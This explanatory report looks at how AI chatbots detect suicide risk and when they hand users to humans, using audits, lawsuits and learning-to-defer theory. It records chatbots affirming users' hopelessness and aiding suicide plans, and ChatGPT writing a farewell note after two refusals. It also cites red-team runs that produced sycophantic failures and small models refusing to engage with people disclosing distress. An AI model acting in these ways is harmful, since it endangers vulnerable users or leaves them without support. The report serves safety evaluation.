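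Three characters on the companion app Character.AI fully recognised the risk in 62 to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17 to 28% of those about a plan. GPT-5.5 stayed close to 100% in both kinds of conversation, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 100% to 77% and Grok 4.3 from 100% to 70%. Part of the decline may come from the scoring. A conversation lost its "recognised" rating if the chatbot missed a single message about planning, and conversations about planning contain more of those messages. Six experts reviewed the definitions in the scoring guide, but one judge model assigned the ratings.

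Recognition was a poor guide to safety in this test too. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them contained five or more instances of harmful behaviour, such as agreeing with the user's hopelessness or helping the plan along. A chatbot can therefore recognise a crisis and still respond harmfully, which is one reason to use a separate system for detection.

### Twenty thousand real conversations

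The conversational model in Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, is trained to recognise suicide and self-harm risk and can refer the user to a crisis line itself. A separate classifier reads the user's messages but not the conversational model's replies. Its fast first stage flags anything possibly relevant, and a slower language model checks those flags. If the language model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the conversational model's replies more closely for up to five turns.

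*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited how the two layers performed for users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI. They took 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, and had a language model judge each one four times. Clinicians read the conversations in which the judge flagged a possible risk and the live classifier had not. The judge was part of the audit and did not protect users.

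| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, already caught by the live classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicide or self-harm risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed cases in which the conversational model gave a referral or other crisis help | 42 | 35 |

(The September count is higher partly because one flag in four runs was enough that month. In December the researchers required three, since the clinicians couldn't keep up.)

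The live classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the conversational model compensated in 77 of them. The clinicians didn't check the 456 conversations that the classifier flagged. Even if all of those were true cases, the classifier would have found only 85% of the cases in this group, which supports having a second layer.

All three remaining failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting a person but didn't recommend a hotline until two sessions later. In the third, Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning any resources, though the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later. That user left feedback saying the urge had gone away. Whether the third case is a failure is debatable, but Stamatis and colleagues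 reasonably counted it as one.

Because this procedure can't find cases that the judge missed, the researchers drew 600 conversations at random from the 20,000 and had clinicians read them without knowing the judge's or the classifier's decisions. The clinicians found six true cases. The judge had flagged all six and five others, giving a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 54.5%. Ash had given crisis resources in all six cases.

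Six out of six is encouraging, but it's a very small number. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54.1% to 100%, so the judge could miss almost half of all cases. The researchers also calculate that Ash failed to give resources in at most 0.5% of all conversations. Only 1% of the conversations contained a true case, however, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean Ash gave no resources in half of those cases.

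### The same detector at a lower base rate

People presumably mention suicide more often to a mental health app than to a general chatbot. Suppose a general chatbot used a detector that, like the judge, caught every true case and wrongly flagged 5 of every 594 other conversations. The table shows what would happen in one million conversations.

| Base rate | True cases, all flagged | False positives | Positive predictive value |
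|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as in the Ash sample) | 10,000 | 8,300 | 54.5% |
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 8,400 | 15% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 8,400 | 6% |

A reviewer would find a real case in half of the flags at Ash, but in one of every six or seven if the base rate were 0.15%.

That base rate is OpenAI's weekly share of users. The rate per conversation is probably lower, because someone who mentions suicide once may have twenty other conversations that week. The bottom row shows how much a lower rate could matter.

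The error rates are uncertain as well. At a base rate of 0.15%, the confidence interval for specificity alone (98.1% to 99.7%) gives a predictive value between about 7% and 33%. If sensitivity were 54.1%, the detector would also miss nearly 700 of the 1,500 true cases. Nobody knows how the error rates would carry over to a general chatbot. Most of its conversations are about topics like spreadsheets, which are easier to rule out than the low moods people bring to Ash. But its users also include novelists, students and people who joke about dying, whose messages may cause false alarms, and Verily's filter was far less specific on unfamiliar data.

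### Detecting a statement and predicting an act

All of these tests measure whether a model understands what someone has written. If the widower writes that he wants to die but never attempts suicide, a detector that flagged him was still right, because he said it and somebody should have responded. Predicting whether he will make an attempt is a different task, and decades of research suggest that nobody does it well.

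The review *Suicide risk assessment* summarises a 2017 meta-analysis in which Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies that followed people over time. Any single risk factor, such as a diagnosis or a history of suicidal thoughts, predicted suicide attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved in 50 years. The review also raises the objection that no therapist judges a patient by one or two factors. A combination of many might predict better.

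*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies, with 35 million records, of algorithms, which can combine many factors, that predicted suicide or hospital treatment for self-harm. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. Only 6 to 17% of the people whom the algorithms classed as high risk went on to have either outcome, which is no better than the older questionnaires. Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias.

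Much of the difficulty in predicting suicide comes from how rare it is. Spittal and colleagues considered a hypothetical, fairly good algorithm whose high-risk label multiplies the odds of suicide by ten. About 2% of people discharged from hospital after self-harm die by suicide within a year, and 17% of those labelled high-risk would do so. In the general population, the yearly rate is about 0.01%, and 0.1% of those labelled high-risk would die by suicide, so the label would be wrong about 999 people for every one it correctly identified.

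Even a direct statement of suicidal thoughts is a limited predictor of suicide. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* describes meta-analyses of current and recently discharged psychiatric inpatients in which suicidal thoughts raised the odds of suicide less than threefold. Among patients with mood disorders, the association was too weak to distinguish from chance. Timing is part of the difficulty. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* notes that suicidal thoughts may begin years before an attempt, while the move from thought to action often takes only days or hours.

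In its guidelines, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using questionnaires to predict suicide or risk tools to decide who gets care. Spittal and colleagues likewise recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated for self-harm and offering all of them effective aftercare. Asking people about suicide is compatible with this advice, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends screening everyone over 12 in mental health services for suicidal thoughts.

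Most of these algorithms used health records to forecast events over months or years, whereas a chatbot can use what a person is writing now, which might help. But none of the detection tests in this section followed users to find out what they did, so the tests provide no evidence that a conversation predicts an attempt in the next few hours. A system can better justify basing a handoff on what the user has said and asked for than on such a prediction. It should be especially reluctant to withhold a handoff because a model has predicted that the user will be fine.

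### Where detection weakens

Some users avoid words that a detector would recognise. Common substitutes such as "unalive" are manageable because developers can collect them, and Nelson and colleagues included slang or masked language in 8.6% of their crisis messages. Private codes are harder to detect. One Ash user explained a system of shapes and colours in which certain colours stood for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the live classifier didn't react, but the conversational model gave crisis resources, presumably because it had the earlier explanation. Any detector that reads messages one at a time would have the same problem as the classifier.

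Long conversations are another weakness, though researchers know little about where in them detection fails. In the DistressBench test, chatbots scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations that mostly had three user turns, but the longer conversations may simply have been harder. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label each turn separately, but dropped the analysis because the labels agreed hardly better than chance. They also had testers hold 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and try to make it fail. The testers recorded at least one serious failure in 18 of them, most often flattering or going along with the user. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, this result doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

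Most of this research is in English. An exception is Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, who studied 383 calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. They transcribed the calls and tested whether models could pick out callers who had described a method, an intention or a plan. The test set for this task had 18 such callers and 42 others:

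- An Arabic-focused model without special training found none of the 18.
- After training on other calls from the helpline, it found 12, with 3 false positives.
- A general model that had the same training, but on English translations, found 16, with 6 false positives.

With so few calls, the difference between 12 and 16 could be luck. But the general model found only 10 of the 18 when trained and tested on the Arabic originals, so the language probably made a difference. As on Reddit, milder suicidal thoughts were harder than plans to separate from ordinary distress. The task may also have been easier than a chatbot's, because the helpline's operators ask the Columbia questions during the call, so a transcript can contain the answers that determined its label.

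Voice adds information that a transcript loses. In *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*, Chiba, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 154 calls to a Chinese hotline into no crisis, low crisis, and medium to high crisis. One model processed the recording and added notes to the transcript about cues such as sobbing or a trembling voice, and a second model classified the call from the annotated transcript. The system's macro F1 was 0.802 with the notes and 0.761 without them. Scores varied by more than that between different splits of the data, so the notes plausibly help, but this is not certain. Training on real calls made a much larger difference, as a general model with the same notes but no such training scored 0.371. Transcription can also introduce errors, and Ma and colleagues note that crying, dialect and overlapping speech make crisis calls hard to transcribe.

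The hardest users to detect are those who conceal their distress, and current tests barely measure how often detectors miss them. Clinicians label a conversation by reading it, so if a suicidal person writes nothing that suggests suicide, the clinicians will mark the conversation as safe, and a detector that doesn't flag it will be scored as correct. Sensitivity measured against everyone who needed help must therefore be lower than the published figures.

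Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones here. Bentley and colleagues instructed some of theirs to reveal little, but clinicians' ratings of how much a user disclosed matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. If a widower mentions only his rent and bad sleep, improving the classifier won't help much, but asking him a direct question might.

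## What do missed cases and needless handoffs cost?

A missed case can end in a death, while a needless handoff can lead to anything from brief irritation to a police visit. The evidence on both is thin. For missed cases, it comes mainly from the families of people who died, and for needless handoffs, it comes mainly from surveys of what people fear might happen.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in early February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later shared the nearly 1,800-page log of Sophie's conversations with ChatGPT. NPR reported her story in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

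Rottenberg left her job in Washington in 2024, travelled for the summer, and was looking for work when she began sleeping badly and feeling anxious. That autumn she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. She didn't tell her parents, her therapist or her best friend that she was suicidal.

She did tell ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. She mostly used it for things like recipes and cover letters, but she had also given it a popular Reddit prompt that made it act as a therapist called Harry. ChatGPT praised her courage and listed steps to take, including seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling 988. Nobody knows whether she called. She also asked it to write a farewell note, and it refused twice before writing one. Her family learned of the conversations months after her death, when her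 friend looked through her laptop.

ChatGPT recognised the danger in what Rottenberg had written and made a referral, but this was still a missed case for every stronger form of handoff. No human learned of the danger while she was alive, although she was living with her parents and seeing a therapist.

The referral also pointed her towards a kind of help she already had. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a non-profit for people with suicidal thoughts, read the log for NPR and noticed that ChatGPT never explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, thinks suggesting help is not enough for someone who intends to die. She would like a trained person to be able to join the conversation.

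Reiley believes that ChatGPT took the place of people her daughter might have confided in, and that her daughter might still be alive if she hadn't used it. That is plausible, but nobody can check it. Reiley says her daughter was deeply ashamed of how badly she was coping, so she might have hidden it just as well without a chatbot.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Reiley and her husband chose not to sue, but many other families have. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them. They also argue that the company had the technology to end such conversations,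 because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is now part of a coordinated proceeding in the San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Its progress so far:

- The proceeding started with 12 cases. The plaintiffs' motion described eight of them, and five of those were wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).
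- In July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects the litigation to take years.
- In August the judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) records.
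- By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

Whether ChatGPT is a service or a product is still a central open question. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product with a defective design.

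One of the newer lawsuits directly concerns a missing handoff. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, and that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

Other courts are hearing related claims. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Claims have also spread beyond suicide and violence. In one suit, parents blame their daughter's death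 on ChatGPT's medical advice (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

OpenAI's defence in a Florida case is most directly relevant to whether a company must bring in a human. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

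Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide, sued the companion app Character.AI and Google before the Raines went to court. AI Productivity, a technology website, reports that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle similar suits over teenagers' mental health. A settlement sets no precedent, so it leaves unanswered what the company owed these users.

### Would a handoff have changed the outcome?

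A log like Rottenberg's can show what the user wrote, how the system replied and who didn't know. A court can learn more by ordering a company to produce its internal records. If the Raines prove that OpenAI's systems flagged their son's conversations at the time, OpenAI could hardly argue that the danger was visible only in hindsight, and the failure would lie in how the company responded to the flag.

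Such cases can't show how often a missed handoff leads to a death, because they come to light only when someone has died. OpenAI's estimates imply that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A survivor's conversation may read like Rottenberg's, but it usually doesn't lead to a lawsuit or a news story.

They also can't show that a particular handoff would have worked. If ChatGPT had offered Rottenberg a live transfer, she might have declined it, since she was already hiding her thoughts from a therapist. A message to her parents looks more promising because she was living with them. But OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature did not exist until May 2026, and it works only if the user has named someone in advance. The shame that kept her from telling her parents could also have kept her from naming them. If she had known that her words might reach them,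 she might not have told ChatGPT either. Her case therefore shows a missed opportunity, but we don't know whether a handoff would have helped.

Many plaintiffs also allege that the chatbot encouraged or supported a suicide. If that is true, better replies might have prevented some of these deaths without a handoff. A family could therefore win its case without showing that a handoff would have helped.

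Researchers could get better evidence by giving similar users different forms of handoff, ideally at random, and tracking what happened to them. Even basic data on Trusted Contact would help. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good, but didn't say how many people had signed up or how often the feature was used.

### What needless handoffs cost

The most worrying cost of a needless handoff is that the user, or someone who hears about it, says nothing next time. Ueda, Heflin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, asked 1,894 US residents aged 18 to 50 about the 988 crisis line. After reading a short description of it, 71.5% said they would probably use it for themselves or someone they knew. But 87.1% had at least one concern:

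- 49.6% worried that the line would send the police.
- 47.7% worried about being forced to go to hospital.
- 33.2% worried about ending up in jail.
- 32.0% worried that the call would not stay private.

Of the 277 respondents who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, 58.1% said they would probably use 988, compared with 73.8% of the rest. Their odds of being willing to use it were still about half as high after the researchers adjusted for depression, stigma, money worries and other differences.

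This is moderate evidence that people fear intervention, but weak evidence that the fear keeps them silent. The respondents were paid members of online panels answering a hypothetical question. The survey oversampled racial minorities, so the percentages don't describe the whole country. The paper cites an earlier, nationally representative survey in which nearly 40% had concerns about police or forced hospital admission. People with suicidal thoughts may also avoid crisis lines for other reasons, such as hopelessness. Respondents weren't asked what they would tell a chatbot that might report them.

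It also measured expectations, not the experiences of people who had undergone active rescue or involuntary admission, so it can't show how often intervention helps or harms them. Ueda and colleagues cite earlier research in which police involvement in mental health crises led to arrests, injuries and shootings. They add that a needless emergency call can bring someone to an overwhelmed emergency department with little mental health care to offer. Those findings show that serious harm happens, but not how often it would result from visits that an AI system might trigger.

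Human review exposes private matters even if nobody contacts the user. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. The allegation concerns review in general, and crisis review may differ. But people can object strongly even when nobody can identify them. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) recounts how Crisis Text Line shared anonymised conversation data with a for-profit spin-off meant to help fund the charity, then ended the arrangement after a swift backlash.

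Neville also describes an Australian survey in which about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis line that relied on automation. This is only indirect evidence about handoffs, because a chatbot bringing in a human is the reverse situation. Still, people seem to care whether they are talking to a person or a machine, and someone who chose a machine because it wouldn't judge them may feel deceived if they discover that a human is reading their messages.

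A handoff can also interrupt support that was helping. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on about 3,200 social media posts about suicide and self-harm. It counted a referral as a refusal to engage only if it replaced a real answer. Depending on the dataset, Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused to engage with 21 to 28% of posts, Llama-3.1-8B with 10 to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini with 3 to 7%. Most of the other models hardly ever refused.

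The refusals seem to happen partly because models process a disclosure as if it were a harmful request. The difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions, none of them about suicide, helped predict which disclosures it would refuse. Suppressing that difference made models engage more but sometimes made their replies riskier. Instructions developed with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies, so a model can be cautious without breaking off the conversation. However, another language model scored the replies, and the study didn't observe how real users reacted.

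Finally, needless handoffs take up reviewers' time. In the earlier example of a million conversations at a base rate of 0.15%, the detector flagged 1,500 true cases and about 8,400 false positives. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the true cases take 125 hours and the false positives take about 700.

### The cost of each form

The table shows who is worse off when a handoff turns out to be unnecessary. The entries are judgements about likely effects, since the research covers only some of them.

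| Form | Cost to the user | Cost to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Brief irritation, or a feeling of rejection if it replaces an answer | Almost none, unless the user calls a busy line without needing it |
| Offer of a live transfer | An interruption and a decision to make | None if the user declines |
| Live transfer | Explaining private matters to a stranger | The counsellor's time, and a longer wait for others |
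| Human review | Loss of privacy, perhaps without knowing it | The reviewer's time and distress, and the privacy of anyone the user mentioned |
| Third-party notification | Exposure, family conflict, or danger if the contact is abusive | Alarm for the contact |
| Active rescue | Fear, possible injury, arrest or unwanted hospital admission, and lost trust | Emergency crews' time, hospital places, and distress for the household |

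A user who gets a helpline number they don't need loses a few seconds and can ignore it. But if the police make an unneeded visit and the neighbours see it, that can't be undone, and the user may have to explain it for years. An error rate that is tolerable for referrals could therefore be indefensible for active rescue.

The system can do harm even if it never flags anyone. Wilcox points out that a user's chosen contact might not accept the invitation to Trusted Contact, which could strain the relationship and worsen the user's mental health.

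### Who bears the errors

If police are more likely to harm members of some groups, a false positive that brings police does more harm to those groups. Ueda and colleagues note that marginalised groups have suffered most from police involvement in mental health crises. Yet 59.9% of Black respondents in their survey would call 911 for a loved one in crisis, compared with 54.0% of White respondents. They add that marginalised groups may have fewer alternatives to 911, so people may be willing to call without trusting the police. Someone who would call for a loved one also may not want a company to send officers to their own home.

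The gap was larger for gender. Among the 41 respondents who identified as neither male nor female, only 34.2% would call 911, and 95.1% had concerns about 988. That group is too small for precise estimates, but a system shouldn't assume that uniformed responders reassure everyone. It can ask users what kind of help they would find safe, which is fairer than guessing from their race or gender.

A system that misreads a user's language can miss someone who needs a human or hand off someone who doesn't. In the study of Lebanese helpline calls, a general model missed more high-risk callers in the Arabic originals than in English translations. The sample was small, but this is some evidence of the first error, and a chatbot with a similar weakness would leave more Arabic speakers without a handoff they needed. A system could also take a regional figure of speech literally and bring in a human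 for someone who was only exasperated, though the study didn't test this.

People already in treatment may account for many of the false positives because they talk openly. Suppose a woman with long-standing suicidal thoughts writes every Sunday that they are back, that she is following her safety plan, and that she will see her therapist on Tuesday. A detector that flags her correctly identifies the suicidal thoughts in her message. But if each flag sends a message to her sister, that could happen 50 times a year because she did what her therapist advised, and she might reasonably stop writing.

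The system can't exempt everyone who mentions a therapist, because Rottenberg had one too. It would be more useful to ask whether the therapist knows about the suicidal thoughts. If not, the system can ask what makes it hard to tell the therapist and help the user find the words.

### Does a missed death outweigh any number of false positives?

A simple argument for acting on every suspicion is that preventing one death is worth any number of needless handoffs, because a user can recover from embarrassment but not from death. Families who have lost someone may find this obvious, and the two harms are indeed not comparable.

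Taken literally, though, the argument would require a handoff in every conversation, because flagging everyone is the only way to guarantee that no case is missed. A more reasonable version gives false positives a small weight. This works well for referrals, because showing a helpline number to thousands of people is worthwhile if one of them calls, provided that the system also answers what they wrote.

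The argument is much weaker for active rescue because false positives can lead to deaths too. Suppose a policy of sending police on slight evidence saves ten people a year, but 20,000 people with suicidal thoughts hear about it and stop confiding in anyone. If one in 1,000 of them dies because they didn't find help they would otherwise have found, the policy causes 20 deaths. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But people may die whether or not police are sent on slight evidence, so the fact that a death is worse than an embarrassment doesn't settle which policy is better.

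The number of needless interventions could also be very large. In the Stockholm study, about one in 540 patients who scored 3 or higher died by suicide within a week. Even if treatment prevented some deaths, sending police to everyone who scored that high could mean hundreds of visits for each person who would otherwise die that week, and the visit might not save that person.

When counsellors can't take every flagged conversation, a stricter detector can get help to more people. Suppose counsellors have time for 2,000 of the 9,900 conversations flagged in the earlier example. If they take them in order of arrival, they will reach only about 300 of the 1,500 people who need them. Now suppose a stricter detector flags 900 people who need help and 900 who don't. The counsellors can take all 1,800 conversations, so they reach three times as many people who need help, even though the stricter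 detector misses 600 whom the first one would have flagged.

Putting the most urgent conversations first would improve the first detector's result, but models are still poor at grading urgency. More counsellors would also help, as would giving the 600 missed people a referral, which needs no counsellor. Learning-to-defer research offers a formula for turning the harms of missed cases and needless handoffs into a threshold, but someone still has to estimate how many people a needless police visit would discourage from speaking up.

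## How does learning-to-defer research decide when to hand over?

The basic rule is to hand a conversation over when doing so has a lower expected loss than leaving it with the AI system. Learning to defer, the branch of machine learning concerned with whether a model or a human should handle each case, extends this rule to humans who make mistakes and have limited time. Researchers have mostly tested it on images, exam questions and fraud, so applying it to people in distress takes some care.

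### From two costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a user needs a particular form of handoff, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If the system hands over, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the user may not have needed it. If it doesn't, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Handing over is better when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

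p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Elkan (2001) derives a general version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and notes that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, not just money. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, since doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. So a company doesn't have to put a price on a death, but it does have to decide how many needless handoffs of a given kind it would accept to avoid one missed case.

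The ratios in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Form of handoff | How many times worse a missed case is than a needless handoff | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | 200 | 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5% |
| Human review | 50 | 1 ÷ 51, or about 2% |
| Active rescue | 1 | 1 ÷ 2, or 50% |

At these ratios, a system should show a helpline number even when it is 99% sure that the user doesn't need one.

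C_FN counts only the difference a handoff would have made to someone who needed it, so the ratio for active rescue doesn't equate a death with an unwanted police visit. Suppose a death counts as 1,000 units of harm, and active rescue saves one more life than a live transfer would for every 100 people who truly need it. Missing one of those people then does 10 units of harm on average. If a needless rescue also does 10 units of harm, counting injuries and the people who stop confiding in anyone, the ratio is 1 to 1 and the threshold is 50%. If rescue saved ten extra lives per 100 people instead of one, the threshold would fall to 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on how well rescue works, and the evidence on that is thin.

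A 50% threshold would also miss many people in danger. Spittal and colleagues point out that prediction algorithms with very high cut-offs are likely to miss more cases than they catch. This is tolerable only if the gentler forms of handoff, which have lower thresholds, reach the people whom active rescue does not.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from someone's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Likewise, a company that sends conversations to reviewers only when the estimated risk is above 20% is treating a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary review, even if nobody there discussed it.

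Some thresholds for suicide prevention do come from economic studies, which Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) summarise in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*. A study of people with severe mental illness in England used a 1% risk of suicide as the threshold for more intensive care, which corresponds to a ratio of 99 to 1. Another, in American primary care, asked how accurate a prediction model would have to be for different interventions to be worth their cost. With a specificity of 95%, safety planning and phone calls were worthwhile if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more of a therapist's time, the figure was 1.7%. (These are averages over everyone flagged, so the least likely patient on the list could have a lower risk.)

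Seyedsalehi and Fazel stress that no threshold is right for every purpose. A clinician might reasonably set a higher risk threshold for admitting a patient who has plenty of support at home.

The rule also fails if p is wrong. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 2% of the conversations to which it assigns a probability of 2% need a handoff. A detector trained on data that was half crises will badly overestimate p in ordinary use, and Elkan gives a correction for this. Suppose such a detector assigns a message a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 0.15%, there are about 666 ordinary messages for every crisis, instead of one as in training, so the corrected odds are 9 to 666, or a probability of about 1.3%. That is enough for a referral in the table above, but not for human review. The correction assumes that crises and ordinary messages otherwise look as they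 did in training, which may not be true. According to Seyedsalehi and Fazel, suicide researchers have almost entirely overlooked calibration.

### Comparing the model with the human

Computer scientists were studying when a program should decline to answer decades before today's chatbots. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject a case instead of classifying it. If the fixed penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a rejection, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

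*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes a later variant that fixes the share of cases the system must answer, rather than the cost of a rejection. This might suit a company that knows how many reviewers it has but can't agree on the costs of errors.

Neither version takes account of what happens to a rejected case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that somebody still has to decide it, and that this person makes mistakes too. They proposed training the model to minimise the errors of the whole system. In simplified form, their objective is

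system loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (human's loss + γ)]

Learning-to-defer research trains a model to minimize total loss, a measure of how wrong decisions are. Each case adds the model's loss if the model decides, or the human's loss plus an optional penalty for the human's time if the model passes the case on. Training can therefore improve the model's decisions and its choice of which cases to pass on at the same time. If the human's loss were the same for every case, this objective would reduce to Chow's reject option.

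Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If it deferred based only on its own confidence, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The same reasoning applies to a human who is biased against a group of patients, so the researchers added an optional penalty for unequal error rates between groups. In tests with simulated decision-makers, the combined system became more accurate or fairer even when those decision-makers were biased or inconsistent.

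Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best rule when all errors are equally bad and the human's time is free. The system should defer if

probability that the human is right on this case ≥ probability that the model is right on this case

If using the human's time carries a penalty, the system should hand over only when the human's advantage is at least as large as that penalty. If some errors are worse than others, the system should compare expected losses instead of probabilities of being right.

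The model's confidence isn't enough to decide when to hand over. Suppose a model is 60% sure whether a short message is a joke, and a reviewer who sees the same message would be right 58% of the time, so asking the reviewer gains nothing. Now suppose the model is 85% sure that another user is safe, but that user's own clinician, who can read his record, would be right 98% of the time. The clinician should get this conversation, even though the model was more confident about it than about the possible joke.

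To teach a model this rule, Mozannar and Sontag treated "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the model for the correct answer on every case, and also for "defer" on cases that the human got right. They proved that minimising the corresponding loss leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The method requires examples of the human's decisions, but not how the human made them.

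### When humans are short of time

If one counsellor is better than the model and all her colleagues at every kind of case, the rules above would send her every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in fraud detection. One model estimates how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A third component assigns cases in batches to minimise the total expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by a modest 8.4% on average. Real analysts may be harder to model.

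*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that when people and models can each take only a limited number of cases, the best policy subtracts from each one's expected accuracy an amount fixed for that person or model, then gives the case to whoever scores highest. The amount, which economists call a shadow price, is larger for those whose time is scarcer. If a company's reviewers can read 1% of conversations, they should therefore get the 1% in which a human has the largest advantage over the model, which may not be the 1% about which the model is least sure.

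Health systems already take capacity into account when they use suicide prediction models. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* describes health system leaders considering cut-offs such as the top 1% or 5% of risk scores. The leaders weigh each cut-off's accuracy against the staff available and how well the intervention works.

A fixed share doesn't help on a night when forty people are already waiting. Lykouris and Weng's *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) added a queue for human review, in which every post sent to the moderators delays others. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, published in October, studied a similar problem for language models. In each round a query may arrive, and the model produces an answer with a level of confidence. The system either gives that answer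 or puts the query in a queue for human experts. The best policy is to defer when

probability that the model is wrong × cost of an error > marginal cost of deferral

The marginal cost of deferral is the cost of the expert's work plus the extra waiting that one more query causes, including for later queries. A chatbot that would otherwise leave the user alone is wrong when the user needed a handoff. The probability on the left is then the probability that the user needs a handoff, and its threshold is the marginal cost divided by the cost of an error.

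Suppose an error carries a penalty of 100, an expert's work a penalty of 5, and each round a person spends in the queue a penalty of 1. The experts finish a case in half of all rounds, so each case takes two rounds on average. In this simplified version, nobody else will arrive, and the round in which a person joins the queue counts as a round of waiting.

| People already waiting | Expected wait in rounds | Marginal cost of deferral | Threshold |
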